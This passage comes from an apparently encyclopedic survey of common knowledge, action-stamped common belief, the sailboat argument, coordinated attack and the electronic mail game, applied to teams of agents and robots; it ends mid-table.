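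The main requirement is that the local events co-occur, meaning that in any history either all of them occur or none do, though possibly at very different times. Suppose that φ is true throughout any history in which one of the events occurs. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that any of these events then guarantees common knowledge of φ, in their sense, exactly when the events co-occur. For example, a pigeon that always delivers its letter can give the sender and recipient common knowledge, even if the flight takes seven or eight hours.

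For the robots, the local events are the two cameras registering the flash. If neither camera can miss a flash or report a false one, these events co-occur, and the varying lag no longer matters. But if either camera might miss the flash, one event can occur without the other, and the robots still lack common knowledge, even under the new definition.

Gonczarowski and Moses show that Aumann's result about agreement still holds under the looser definition of common knowledge, which would be of little use without the consequences of the original. If two agents start with the same probabilities, they cannot have common knowledge, in the new sense, that they now assign different probabilities to a fact.

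This holds only for facts that do not change during a history. Suppose Alice writes "It is raining today" in a letter on Monday, and Bob reads it on Tuesday, when it is sunny. Alice gives the sentence probability 1 when she writes it and Bob gives it probability 0 when he reads it, yet both probabilities can be common knowledge between them. A statement about rain at noon on Monday would avoid the problem. Robots that use this definition should attach times to facts that can change.

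The new definition also does not make simultaneous action possible. Alice and Bob can have common knowledge between her sending and his receiving and still be unable to choose the same instant to act. The definition is better suited to tasks with deadlines, in which each agent can do its part when its own event occurs.

### Common belief at the time of acting

In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) reach a similar idea from the study of teamwork. They argue that earlier theories, which required agents acting together to have mutual belief about what they will all do, are too strict when the agents act at different times.

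In the main example, General Y finds an enemy camped in a valley, but her forces are too weak to win alone. She knows that General Z will reach the hill at noon the next day, that he has not heard about the enemy, and that she must leave before he arrives. As her training recommends, she sets traps to slow the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them.

At 11:30 the next morning, Y receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z and concludes there will be no battle. Z arrives at noon, hears about the traps, then attacks. The traps stop the enemy's retreat, and the enemy loses.

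The generals seem to have won together, but they never had mutual belief about their plan. Before noon, Z did not know the enemy was there, and from 11:30 on, Y believed Z would never arrive. However, when Y set the traps, she believed that Z would attack and that he would know about the traps when he did. When Z attacked, he believed that Y had set the traps expecting this. The same pattern continues through every level of belief about the other's beliefs.

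Friedenberg and Halpern first describe this as time-stamped common belief, in which the team considers each agent's beliefs at one chosen time. They then change the story so that Y sets traps in two places at different times. No single time covers both of her actions, so they define action-stamped common belief:

- Everyone believes φ in the action-stamped sense if each agent believes φ whenever it is acting as part of the group's plan.
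- φ is action-stamped common belief if everyone believes φ in this sense, everyone believes in this sense that everyone does, and so on without end.

Friedenberg and Halpern prove that φ is action-stamped common belief in every possible situation if and only if, in every possible situation, agents believe φ whenever they act. The higher levels of belief need no separate check, because this condition also holds in all the situations that the agents consider possible.

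Friedenberg and Halpern connect this with joint behaviour by taking φ to be the statement that every member acts whenever it is supposed to. They propose that in truly joint behaviour, each agent believes φ whenever it acts. Given that requirement, action-stamped common belief is necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. Someone who thinks joint behaviour requires less, or also requires shared intentions, could still reject the conclusion. They agree that ordinary mutual belief is necessary if the agents have to act simultaneously.

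Their invented rescue example shows why the difference could matter for a robot. After an earthquake, rescuers enter a collapsed building and secure parts of the roof so that a robot can safely remove it. This work makes it more dangerous for them to leave, so they depend on the robot to get them out. The commander expects the robot to arrive within two or three hours, but it takes nearly eight. By then, the robot cannot rule out that the rescuers have given up on it.

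If the robot required mutual belief, it would not start, and everyone would have to wait a week for heavier machinery. It would go ahead if it used action-stamped common belief instead, because the rescuers believed in the plan when they secured the roof.

Both examples depend on the first agent's work not being undone. If General Y had been close enough to collect her traps after hearing the false report, Z could not have relied solely on what she believed when she set them. He would also have needed some assurance that she had not changed her mind.

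### Where the two proposals disagree

According to Gonczarowski and Moses, action-stamped common belief holds in Rubinstein's electronic mail game, where messages can get lost, but their redefined common knowledge does not.

The two concepts differ in whether the other agent's event has to occur. For Alice and Bob to have the redefined common knowledge, Bob must receive the message in every history in which Alice sends it. Action-stamped common belief concerns only what Bob believes if he acts, so he meets the condition automatically if he never acts.

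Suppose the escort destroys the radar and radios the news over an unreliable link, and the transport climbs only if it hears the message. The escort's part of the plan is to send the message, and the transport's part is to climb. Each helicopter believes that the radar is gone when it does its part, so they have action-stamped common belief. But the message may get lost, so sending and receiving it do not co-occur. The helicopters therefore lack common knowledge in Gonczarowski and Moses's sense.

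If the helicopters only need to avoid acting while the radar stands, action-stamped common belief that it is gone is enough. If the escort will be in danger unless the transport follows, the escort needs to believe that the transport will act, and an unreliable radio cannot guarantee this. Friedenberg and Halpern's condition for joint behaviour can distinguish the two cases. It fails if the plan requires the transport to climb whenever the radar is gone, because the escort cannot believe that the transport will do its part.

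The disagreement is therefore partly about what each idea is for. Gonczarowski and Moses want to preserve the consequences of common knowledge, and some of these fail when messages can get lost. They argue against calling anything that survives such losses common knowledge. For teams with unreliable messages, they suggest changing common *p*-belief in the same way, so that it describes how confident each agent is when its own event occurs.

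### Planning models with synchronous steps

Most of these difficulties disappear in the models researchers commonly use to plan for teams. One such model, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), describes a team whose members share one reward but each see only part of the world. Every agent receives an observation at each time step, as in Pynadath and Tambe's model. The agents in effect share a clock, and Fagin and colleagues note that systems with a shared clock have no temporal imprecision.

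*On the Complexity of Determinations* finds similar hidden assumptions in distributed computing. For example, one standard model assumes common knowledge of which processes are taking part. Without this assumption, the processes would need an extra round of synchronization to establish that common knowledge.

For a robot team, the assumption can fail when one step ends and the next begins after one robot has seen the event but before another has. If two cameras register a flash 10 milliseconds apart and each step lasts one second, one robot will record the flash a step before the other about 1 percent of the time. With steps of 50 milliseconds, this happens about 20 percent of the time. Longer steps make the problem rarer, but they make the robots slower to react.

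A designer can put the lag back into the model by letting each agent see the flash either in the step when it happens or one step later. The robots still share a perfect clock, but if the flash can come at any step, they are in the same position as Alice and Bob with an undated message. Each robot sees the flash within a step of the other, but the flash never becomes common knowledge.

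## When teammates perceive the same thing slightly differently

Synchronized clocks can establish when two agents notice something, but not how it looks to each of them. Two cameras can photograph the same object at the same instant and still measure it slightly differently. Lederman (2017) argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that such differences prevent common knowledge of even the most obvious facts.

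In the main example, Roman and Columba are ideal reasoners on a game show. They can see each other's faces and the middle of the stage. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with a boat chosen at random from many sizes. If the new mast is taller than 100 cm and both players press their buttons, each wins $1,000. A player who presses alone, or presses when the new mast is not taller, pays $100. In this case, the new mast is 300 cm tall.

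It seems to be out in the open between Roman and Columba that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Lederman calls such facts public, in an everyday sense looser than the definition of a public event. He argues that this public fact is not common knowledge.

### The sailboat argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Roman and Columba draw all the logical conclusions that the argument needs.
2. If the mast looks *r* cm tall to one player, that player cannot rule out that it is *r* cm tall.
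3. If the mast looks *r* cm tall to one player, that player cannot rule out that it looks 0.97*r* cm tall to the other.

The premises also have to be common knowledge, so Lederman has the hosts openly teach the players how accurate human vision is and that both players are ideal reasoners.

Premise 2 is only that the players have no reason to distrust their eyes. Premise 3 rests on an estimate from the psychology of perception. Lederman supposes that when two masts differ in height by 3 percent, people correctly judge which is taller 80 percent of the time, which is close to what experiments on similar tasks have found. Being right 80 percent of the time is not enough for knowledge. If a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, nobody knows that the next toss will be heads. So if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, he cannot rule out that it is 291 cm tall. If it is, it may look 291 cm tall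 to Columba.

Suppose the mast does look 300 cm tall to Roman. He cannot rule out that it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it did, she could not rule out that it looks about 282 cm tall to him. If that were so, he could not rule out that it looks about 274 cm tall to her. Each step reduces the height by 3 percent:

| Steps | Height the mast might seem to have | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 291.0 cm | Columba |
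| 2 | 282.3 cm | Roman |
| 10 | 221.2 cm | Roman |
| 20 | 163.1 cm | Roman |
| 30 | 120.3 cm | Roman |
| 36 | 100.2 cm | Roman |
| 37 | 97.2 cm | Columba |

By premise 2, if the mast looked 97.2 cm tall to Columba, she could not rule out that this was its real height. The actual situation is therefore linked by thirty-eight steps to one where the mast is shorter than the toy's. So "The mast is taller than 100 cm" is not known at the 38th level, which means it is not common knowledge.

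More accurate perception would only make the chain longer. The chain would pass 100 cm after 110 steps if the variation were 1 percent, and after 1,099 steps if it were 0.1 percent. For two robots with rangefinders whose readings might differ by a millimetre, it would reach 100 cm in 2,000 steps. Common knowledge requires every level, so any fixed amount of variation prevents it.

Lederman describes the sailboat argument as an elaboration of Halpern and Moses's point about timing. It also resembles an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that people can know something without knowing that they know it. But the sailboat argument does not assume this limit on self-knowledge. It works even if Roman knows exactly how the mast looks to him, as long as he does not know exactly how it looks to Columba.

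### From the mast to everything else

Lederman extends the argument from heights to facts such as "there is a sailboat on the stage", where a critic might still reject it, by varying the boat's width, curvature and colour along with its height. Neither player can rule out that the boat looks slightly more distorted to the other. After enough steps of this reasoning, it might look like a large piece of canvas hanging from a pole. Similar steps through pitch and volume turn a spoken announcement into animal noises, so the players do not even have common knowledge that anyone spoke.

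The last extension concerns the players themselves. Roman might look a little greyer, squatter and lumpier to Columba than he is. Repeating this step eventually leads to a situation where Roman is a rock. Rocks know nothing, so at the next level Roman and Columba have no shared knowledge of anything.

People also rely on memory, touch and what others tell them, and these sources can rule out many odd appearances. Lederman replies that even all this information together is not perfectly precise. It cannot rule out some small variations, and the chain can be built from those.

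He grants that this does not prove that people never have common knowledge, because ordinary people seldom share detailed information about the accuracy of their senses. But lacking that information seems unlikely to help them reach common knowledge, since someone who does not know how accurate a partner's eyes are can usually rule out fewer possibilities.

### Common belief and its approximations

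The chain does not depend on the fact that whatever is known is true. Lederman replaces "know" with "justifiably believe" and finds the premises at least as plausible. If an ideal reasoner believes only what is justified, Roman and Columba also lack common belief that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Each believes it, but at some higher level one of them lacks the required belief about what the other believes.

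The problem can also arise for common *p*-belief. Roman can be almost certain that the mast looks taller than 100 cm to Columba, but he also gives some probability to its looking slightly shorter to her than to him. Lederman shows that if, for some fixed percentage, the probability that it looks shorter to her by that percentage is always more than 1 − *p*, the chain still works.

Whether this condition holds depends on which masts the players might see. If all heights over a very wide range are equally likely, and errors are the same size at every height and equally likely in either direction, then a player who sees the mast as 300 cm tall thinks the other player is equally likely to see it as taller or shorter than that.

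Take any *p*-evident event in which both players *p*-believe the mast is taller than 100 cm. There is a lowest height the mast can seem to have in this event. A player who sees that height thinks there is an even chance that the mast looks shorter to the other player, which would mean the event is not occurring. So *p* cannot be more than 0.5.

The result is very different if the hosts have only two boats, with masts of 50 cm and 300 cm. Suppose each is equally likely, and the players' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percent. When the mast is 300 cm tall and looks between 250 and 350 cm tall to both players, both are almost certain that all of this is true, so the event is *p*-evident for a *p* above 0.999999. Small differences in perception therefore undermine mutual belief most when the thing perceived can itself vary by small amounts. They matter less when the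 possibilities are far apart, as with the two boats or a radar that is either standing or in pieces.

Both calculations assume that the players are commonly certain of the possible heights and the sizes of the errors. Lederman objects to this kind of assumption. The theorems that make common *p*-belief useful usually assume common certainty about payoffs and starting probabilities. If common certainty is possible, he argues, the players can also be commonly certain of the premises that rule out common *p*-belief about the mast. Otherwise, the theorems do not apply. He knows of no convincing case for common *p*-belief that doesn't assume common certainty.

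### Knowing how things look to someone else

In a 2022 article in *Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Immerman argues that premise 3 has widespread exceptions because people often know that something does not look slightly different to someone else.

A single exception to premise 3 can be enough to block the argument if the chain of steps cannot get around it. Suppose again that the hosts have only the two boats, and that it is common knowledge that errors never exceed 10 percent. The taller mast then looks between 270 and 330 cm tall to each player, and the shorter one between 45 and 55 cm. If the mast looks 270 cm tall to one player, that player knows it is the taller one, and so knows it cannot look 262 cm tall to the other. Premise 3 therefore fails at 270 cm. Whenever the taller boat is on the stage, both players know it, so its presence is a public event.

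Lederman could answer that the players learned about the two boats by listening to the hosts, and the announcement may have sounded slightly different to each of them. Lederman could then build the chain from the sounds instead of the heights. The strict limit on errors is also doubtful for human vision, which is occasionally wrong by a large amount. It is more reasonable for a digital sensor with a few possible outputs, but the manufacturer's guarantee covers only a sensor that is working properly. Immerman's objection is therefore most useful where the members of a team can take such guarantees for granted.

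### Public facts without common knowledge

Another response is to accept that the height of the mast is not common knowledge but deny that public facts have to be common knowledge. Bozdag and Roy apply Lewis's account to the sailboat. The basis is the players' open view of the stage and each other, which gives both players reasons to believe, at every level, that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

Roman also has a reason to believe that *if* the mast were 290 cm tall, Columba could not rule out 280 cm. But he has no reason to believe that it is 290 cm tall, only no way to rule it out. The chain in the sailboat argument consists of possibilities like this, so it can run below 100 cm without giving anyone a reason to believe that the mast is that short.

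Bozdag and Roy check that these claims are consistent by building a formal model in which each player ranks situations by plausibility. A player has reason to believe whatever is true in the most plausible of the situations they cannot rule out.

In the central situation of the model, the mast is 300 cm tall. With a margin of error of 10 cm, each player also considers 290 and 310 cm possible, but less plausible. At each of those heights, the other player would consider heights another 10 cm up or down possible, and so on. A drawing of the model looks like a butterfly, with the true height at the centre and the remoter possibilities in the wings.

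The players can reach a mast of 100 cm in 20 steps along a wing of the butterfly, where each step goes to a situation that one of them cannot rule out. They therefore do not have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. But if each step goes only to a situation that a player finds most plausible, the chain stays in the centre, so the players have reasons to believe at every level that the mast is taller than 100 cm. The full model has a separate butterfly for each possible height, which represents what the players would have reason to believe if the mast were that tall.

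This result requires a single most plausible height. If Roman found 299 and 300 cm equally plausible, and a Columba who saw 299 cm found 298 and 299 cm equally plausible, the lowest plausible height would fall by a centimetre at each step in the chain of reasons. The model also gives both players the same best estimate, although the sailboat argument is about masts that look different to different people. It seems possible to fix this by assuming that each player finds it most plausible that the other's estimate matches their own. Roman's reasons would then stay at 300 cm and Columba's at, say, 295 cm, and both would support "taller than 100 cm" at every level.

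Thomason (2021), in *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning*, defends common belief by treating belief as what someone takes for granted when making a particular decision. For example, people normally assume an email has arrived, but stop assuming it once they realize a lost message would lead to a large fine. Under Thomason's proposed default rule for groups, someone who assumes a fact also assumes that the others assume it, unless something abnormal suggests otherwise. Applying this rule repeatedly gives common belief without a separate check of each level of belief about others' beliefs.

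Under this rule, Roman can ignore the possibility that the mast looks much shorter to Columba. This seems sensible when he stands to win $1,000 or lose $100. If pressing alone cost a million dollars, he might reasonably stop ignoring that possibility. A robot could use the same rule, tolerating less doubt in more dangerous tasks. Its assumption about a teammate could still be wrong, since mutual beliefs can be false.

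Thomason is also suspicious of the sailboat argument because it resembles an old paradox. If a mast that looks 300 cm tall to someone also looks any height they can't tell apart from 300 cm, then it follows by small steps that it looks every height at once. But a referee gave Thomason a version that avoids this problem. Two people receive consecutive whole numbers greater than 1, and each sees only their own. One has 2 and the other has 3. The person with 3 cannot rule out that the other has 4, someone with 4 could not rule out 5, and so on. They therefore have no common belief that both numbers are below 10, or even below a million. Nothing in this case is vague, so the resemblance to the paradox does not refute the argument. Thomason again answers that people may simply settle on a convenient limit, such as 10.

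### Joint attention

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to build mutual belief out of separate individual beliefs. In *Joint Attention*, Peacocke (2002) gives the example of two parents watching their son take his first steps. Each sees the boy and sees the other watching him, and nothing is hidden between them. Peacocke argues that the parents perceive this openness rather than infer it.

Two people's attention may not be open even if each sees the other watching the same thing. Suppose they stand on opposite sides of a pane of glass, and each mistakenly thinks it is a one-way mirror that hides them from the other. Both watch an animal off to one side. Each sees that the other is watching it too, but neither thinks the other can see this.

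On Peacocke's account, two people attend jointly to an object if three conditions hold:

- They are both attending to it.
- Each is aware that their attention is open to the other's view, and that any perception of this attention is in turn available for the other to perceive.
- Each is aware that they are both in this whole state of awareness.

The last condition refers to the state it belongs to, so it can supply further levels without listing them. A person can work out a particular level when necessary, but not all of them. Peacocke argues that six-year-olds can attend jointly to a candle without any theory of what normal people see. He thinks people learn such general facts from open encounters like this one, so joint attention comes before most cases of common knowledge.

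The philosopher John Campbell also thinks that the usual analysis misses something people experience directly. According to *Common Knowledge and Experience in Social Space*, his work points towards explaining common knowledge by the perceivers' situation instead of by relations between their mental states. Peacocke is wary of simply saying that each person experiences the other as a co-attender. If "co-attender" means only someone attending to the same thing, the description also fits the people at the glass. If it means someone attending jointly, the description assumes what it is supposed to explain.

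Lederman finds the arguments for including common knowledge in the definition of joint attention unconvincing. He defines joint attention as a pattern of eye movements in which two people look at an object and then each checks that the other is looking too. A robot could do this by tracking where its partner's camera points. Since this definition does not mention beliefs about beliefs, the sailboat argument does not affect it.

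The sailboat argument is a bigger problem for Peacocke's view. Roman may well see that Columba sees a mast taller than 100 cm, which gives him a second level of knowledge without inference. But Peacocke also holds that people in joint attention could in principle reach any particular level. If the argument is right, Roman and Columba cannot reach the 38th, however carefully they think. Peacocke could give up the claim that people can reach any level and still hold that openness is perceptual.

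### How people judge what others know

In studies published in 2014, Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker asked people to imagine themselves in games such as a stag hunt. Two hunters who cannot talk must each decide whether to go after large prey, which takes both of them, or settle for smaller prey alone. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) recount in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that participants were more likely to choose the large prey if a public smoke signal had announced it than if the hunters had learned of it through a series of one-way messages.

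That result does not show what people were thinking, because a public signal might make them cooperate without any thought about beliefs, much as corals spawn together at the full moon. De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked people what characters in a story believed about each other's beliefs. They wanted to know whether people build up these beliefs one level at a time or infer them from an event being publicly conspicuous.

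In the first study, 60 people recruited online each read three short stories, after the researchers had excluded nine others who failed comprehension checks. Each story gave the characters a different kind of information. The story about a car crash had these versions:

| Information | What happens |
|---|---|
| Asymmetrical | Edward sees the crash. Sally's roommate phones her about it and mentions that Edward saw it. |
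| Reciprocal | The roommate also tells Edward about the phone call. |
| Public | Edward and Sally are gardening together when the crash happens in front of them. |

Participants then rated, on a scale up to 100, how certain they were that Edward was having each of several thoughts. The simplest was that a crash had happened. The next was that Sally knew he was aware of the crash, which adds two layers of knowledge. Other thoughts added four and six layers.

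When the crash was public, the average rating was 87.7 for the simplest thought, 76.2 with two added layers, 74.1 with four and 72.5 with six. When the information was asymmetrical, ratings for thoughts with added layers were far lower.

The small drop from two layers to six is hard to explain if people build up each level separately. Adding the first two layers reduced the average rating by about 13 percent. If each further pair had reduced it by the same percentage, the average would have been about 66 with four layers and 58 with six. The evidence is not conclusive, because each longer thought began with the shorter one and people may have repeated an earlier answer.

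A thought with 18 layers is hard to follow, so the researchers asked about one indirectly. Participants chose which of three commentators they agreed with. Art thought Edward and Sally had the relevant knowledge at any number of layers, Bart thought they did not, and Hart had no idea. When the event was public, 63.3 percent of participants agreed with Art, compared with 23.3 percent when the information was asymmetrical.

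The second study used cartoons, in case the long sentences had been the main difficulty. The researchers kept 57 of the 59 people they recruited, and each watched four videos about two library guards and a spilled cup of coffee. In one, the guards saw the spill separately. In another, each secretly saw the other watching it. In a third, they also discovered later, from security footage, that the other had seen them watching. In the fourth, they stood in full view of each other.

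With the guards in full view, participants rated the layered thoughts almost as highly as the simple thought that someone had spilled coffee. For the 18-layer thought, 89.5 percent agreed with Art, compared with 17.5 percent when the guards had seen the spill separately.

Participants also made mistakes in the other direction. When the guards had no idea that anyone else had seen the spill, participants should have rated the layered thoughts close to zero, but their average ratings were between 30 and 36. Reluctance to use the bottom of the scale may explain some of this. De Freitas and colleagues think people also tend to assume that others share what they know. Two of the three researchers made an error of this kind when designing the study. They credited the characters with a level of belief that the story did not support, so they left out a question that would have separated two of the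 conditions. Lederman cites earlier experiments with a similar pattern, in which distracted people tended to coordinate when they should not have, rather than fail to coordinate when they should have.

The two sets of experiments are fairly good evidence that people take a conspicuous public event as a reason to attribute many levels of belief to others, and that such events make people more willing to cooperate. The experiments cannot show that all those levels exist. De Freitas and colleagues compare their participants with an ideal observer who accepts every level after a public event, so they count agreement with Art as correct. The sailboat argument challenges this standard. If it is sound, Art would be wrong about Roman and Columba even if every participant agreed with him, because the pair's knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm ends by the 38th level.

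## How much mutual belief joint action needs

What Roman and Columba stand to win or lose determines whether they should press their buttons without the 38th level. In 1978, the computer scientist Jim Gray described a problem in which no finite number of levels is enough.

### Coordinated attack

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

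Suppose General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn" and it arrives. A does not know that it has arrived, so A will not attack. B realizes this and sends back a confirmation, which also arrives. But B does not know that the confirmation has arrived, so B cannot count on A to attack. As Halpern and Moses explain, each message that gets through adds at most one level of knowledge about the attack.

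No number of delivered messages is enough for the generals to attack. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if it doesn't arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary, so a smaller number would have worked, which is a contradiction. The smallest number cannot be zero either, because B would then know nothing about the attack.

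Halpern and Moses connect this to common knowledge with two theorems about protocols. A protocol is a set of rules for what each general does, given the messages so far and the time. It is correct if neither general ever attacks alone.

The first theorem is that whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, they have common knowledge that they are attacking. If A attacks, the protocol makes A attack in every situation A cannot tell apart from the actual one. Because the protocol is correct, B attacks in all those situations too, so A knows that both are attacking. B knows this too, by the same reasoning. The joint attack is therefore a public event, which makes it common knowledge.

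The second theorem is that unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge. If the last message to arrive on a given night had been lost instead, at least one general would not notice the difference. Common knowledge cannot begin or end without every member noticing, so the generals have common knowledge of the same facts either way. Repeating this argument for each earlier message shows that they have the same common knowledge as on a night when no messages arrive. They do not attack on that night, so they never have common knowledge of an attack. Together, the theorems imply that under a correct protocol the generals never attack, even if every message gets through.

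Fagin and colleagues point out that agents with finitely many local states need only some finite level of mutual belief, but cannot reach even that level through unreliable messages. The difficulty therefore does not come from requiring infinitely many levels.

### What makes the result so strong

The impossibility result depends on four assumptions:

- The protocol must never let a general attack alone, however unlikely the circumstances.
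- Neither general attacks if no messages arrive.
- All messages may fail from any moment on, and a general who hears nothing cannot rule out that none of their own messages arrived.
- Each general's behaviour follows from their history and clock, with no random choices.

Halpern and Moses make the last assumption mainly for simplicity. The second assumption matters more. If the generals had agreed beforehand to attack at dawn and had perfectly synchronized clocks, they could attack without sending any messages, because the time would be common knowledge.

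The first assumption is the most demanding. Suppose A sends ten messengers with the same order and attacks at dawn regardless, while B attacks if at least one messenger arrives. If each messenger independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that A attacks alone is one in ten billion. The protocol is still incorrect by Halpern and Moses's definition, but few generals would reject it over so small a risk.

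### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, replaced the absolute guarantee with probabilities and payoffs. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, uses a version in which a fair coin decides whether conditions are good or bad. Two players, Row and Column, then each choose to act or wait:

| Conditions | Both wait | Only one acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
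| Good | 0 each | −2 for the one who acts, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Bad | 0 each | −2 for the one who acts, 0 for the other | −2 each |

Only Row learns the conditions. If they are good, his computer automatically sends a message to Column's computer. Each computer confirms every message it receives, until a message gets lost. Each player then sees how many messages his own computer has sent. Suppose each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost.

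If both players choose whatever gives them the highest expected payoff, and are commonly certain that they do, neither ever acts. The argument goes up one message at a time:

1. If Row's computer has sent nothing, he knows that conditions are bad, so he waits.
2. If Column's computer has sent nothing, the probability of bad conditions is 10/11. Even if Row would certainly act in good conditions, acting would give her an expected payoff of −2 × 10/11 + 1 × 1/11 = −19/11. She waits.
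3. If Row's computer has sent one message, either that message or Column's confirmation got lost. The probability that his own got lost is 10/19, and in that case Column waits, by step 2. Acting would give him at most −2 × 10/19 + 1 × 9/19 = −11/19. He waits.
4. If Column's computer has sent one message, the probability that it got lost is again 10/19. In that case Row has sent only one message and waits, by step 3. So Column waits too.

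The same reasoning applies to every higher number of messages. After a hundred messages each, the players know that conditions are good, each knows that the other knows this, and so on for many levels, but they still wait.

A more reliable network does not help. When a player receives no confirmation, their own last message is always more likely to have been lost than the confirmation, because the confirmation can get lost only if that message arrived. Each player therefore thinks the other is less than 50% likely to have received it. With these payoffs, a player should act only if the other is at least two-thirds likely to act.

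Reducing the loss from acting alone makes joint action easier. If the loss were 0.8 instead of 2, Row's expected payoff from acting after sending one message would be 9/19 − 0.8 × 10/19 = 1/19, provided Column acts once she receives it. Both players could then sensibly act as soon as they knew conditions were good.

Whether agents coordinate also depends on the rules of communication. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that coordination still fails with more realistic timing, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. But Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, let the players decide whether to send messages, when sending one lowers their payoff. In one equilibrium, a player sends a single message, and the players coordinate whenever it arrives. Coles and Shorrer, in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic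 Mail Game*, show that larger groups may be able to coordinate if their messages tend to arrive or fail together.

### When common p-belief is enough

Monderer and Samet proved that common *p*-belief can support nearly the same behaviour as common knowledge when *p* is close to 1, so the mail game does not show that anything short of common knowledge is useless.

Their result concerns strict equilibria, in which each player would do worse by being the only one to change strategy. Suppose a game has a strict equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, and the players then become slightly unsure of the payoffs. If the payoffs are very likely to be common *p*-belief, for *p* close enough to 1, the uncertain game also has an equilibrium in which the players very probably do the same as before.

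In a two-player game like this one, the payoffs determine how large *p* has to be. If acting together brings each player a gain *G* and acting alone costs the one who acts *L*, a player should act when the other's probability of acting is at least

*L* / (*G* + *L*)

Call this threshold *p*. The proof then has three steps:

1. Require each player to act whenever that player *p*-believes that the good payoffs are common *p*-belief.
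2. Find an equilibrium for the choices that this requirement leaves open.
3. Check that the requirement asks nothing unreasonable. A player bound by it gives at least probability *p* to the other being bound too, so acting is that player's best choice anyway.

In the mail game the threshold is 2/3, but the good conditions are never common *p*-belief for any *p* of 1/2 or more, so the theorem does not apply.

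Roman and Columba are much better off. With $1,000 to win and $100 to lose, their threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. Even if all heights over a wide range are equally likely, they can have common 0.5-belief that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Since 0.5 is above the threshold, both pressing is an equilibrium even though they lack the 38th level of mutual belief.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable equilibrium exists. Both players waiting may also be an equilibrium, and common *p*-belief about the payoffs is not enough for them to know which to expect.

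### Believing every level is not always enough

Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, distinguishes common *p*-belief from a weaker notion, iterated *p*-belief. Two agents have iterated *p*-belief in an event if each *p*-believes it, each *p*-believes that the other does, each *p*-believes that the other *p*-believes that the first does, and so on. Common *p*-belief requires more, because at each level both agents must *p*-believe that *both* meet the level below.

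The difference comes from combining uncertain beliefs. One of Morris's small examples, retold with the two guards, has *p* = 0.6. Ines knows which situation is the actual one. Omar has narrowed it down to three equally likely situations, of which the second is the actual one:

| Situation | Is there a burglar, and does Ines 0.6-believe it? | Does Ines 0.6-believe that Omar 0.6-believes it? |
|---|---|---|
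| First | Yes | No |
| Second | Yes | Yes |
| Third | No | Yes |

Omar gives each column's "yes" a probability of 2/3, which is above 0.6, but he gives only 1/3 to both being true at once. The burglary is therefore a case of iterated 0.6-belief, since each chain of beliefs about beliefs holds separately. Common 0.6-belief would require Omar to give the combination a probability of at least 0.6.

Iterated belief and common belief are the same when belief means certainty, because someone who is certain of each of two things is certain of both together. When belief falls short of certainty, they can differ greatly. Morris proves that for any *r* and *p* with 1/2 < *r* ≤ *p* < 1, an event can be iterated *p*-belief almost all the time without ever being common *r*-belief.

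Morris then builds a game in which this gap prevents coordination. Each player gains 9 if both act, and a player who acts alone loses 10, so acting is worthwhile only for a player who is at least about 53 percent sure that the other will act. The players almost always have iterated 0.999-belief that these are the payoffs. But one player has a reason to wait after one particular observation, and this makes waiting the better choice after each of the other observations in turn, so neither player ever acts.

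The largest gaps between iterated and common *p*-belief may require an enormous number of possible situations. Morris's construction uses roughly 5 × 10¹³²¹³ situations to get iterated 0.999-belief without common 0.501-belief. He proves only that at least nine are necessary, so much smaller examples may exist. If the number of situations is fixed, then for any level *q* below 1, iterated *p*-belief implies common *q*-belief when *p* is high enough.

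The gap is also small when *r* is below 1/2. If an event is iterated *p*-belief 99 percent of the time, it is common 0.4-belief at least 97 percent of the time, as long as *p* is at least 0.4. The problem is therefore much less severe for tasks in which an agent loses less by acting alone than it gains by acting together with the others.

Morris considers players who each respond in every round with the best response to what the other did in the previous round. Whether they keep acting together depends on iterated *p*-belief, whereas players looking for strategies that are already best responses to each other need common *p*-belief to act together.

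### A team with one reward

In the mail game, each player cares only about their own payoff. The teams that Pynadath and Tambe study share one reward, and a designer can fix their policy in advance, specifying what each member does after each possible observation. The following example is an original calculation, not a published result.

Two agents watch for an event that each independently notices with probability *q* = 0.9. If both act, the team earns 10. If only one acts, the team loses *c*. There are no false sightings, and acting without having seen the event is not worth the risk. Each agent's policy is to act if it saw the event.

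| If the event occurs | Probability | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents see it | 0.81 | 10 |
| Only one sees it | 0.18 | −*c* |
| Neither sees it | 0.01 | 0 |

The expected reward, given that the event occurs, is

0.81 × 10 − 0.18*c* = 8.1 − 0.18*c*

A team that never acts earns 0, so the policy is better as long as *c* is below 45. On average, the policy earns 6.3 when *c* = 10 and loses 2.7 when *c* = 60.

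The agents never have mutual belief in the event. They act on the first level of belief alone, which is worth the occasional miscoordination if the penalty for it, *c*, is less than 5*q*/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the detection probability. This limit is 5 for *q* = 0.5 and 495 for *q* = 0.99. Coordinated attack in effect makes *c* infinite, so no detection probability below 1 is high enough.

The mail game shows why a team like this need not unravel. Suppose that Row and Column both want to maximize the sum of their payoffs, and their policy is to act as soon as they know that conditions are good. If Row's computer has sent one message, Column has still probably received nothing. The difference is that Row now also counts what happens to Column if he waits:

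| Row's choice after one message | Expected team reward |
|---|---|
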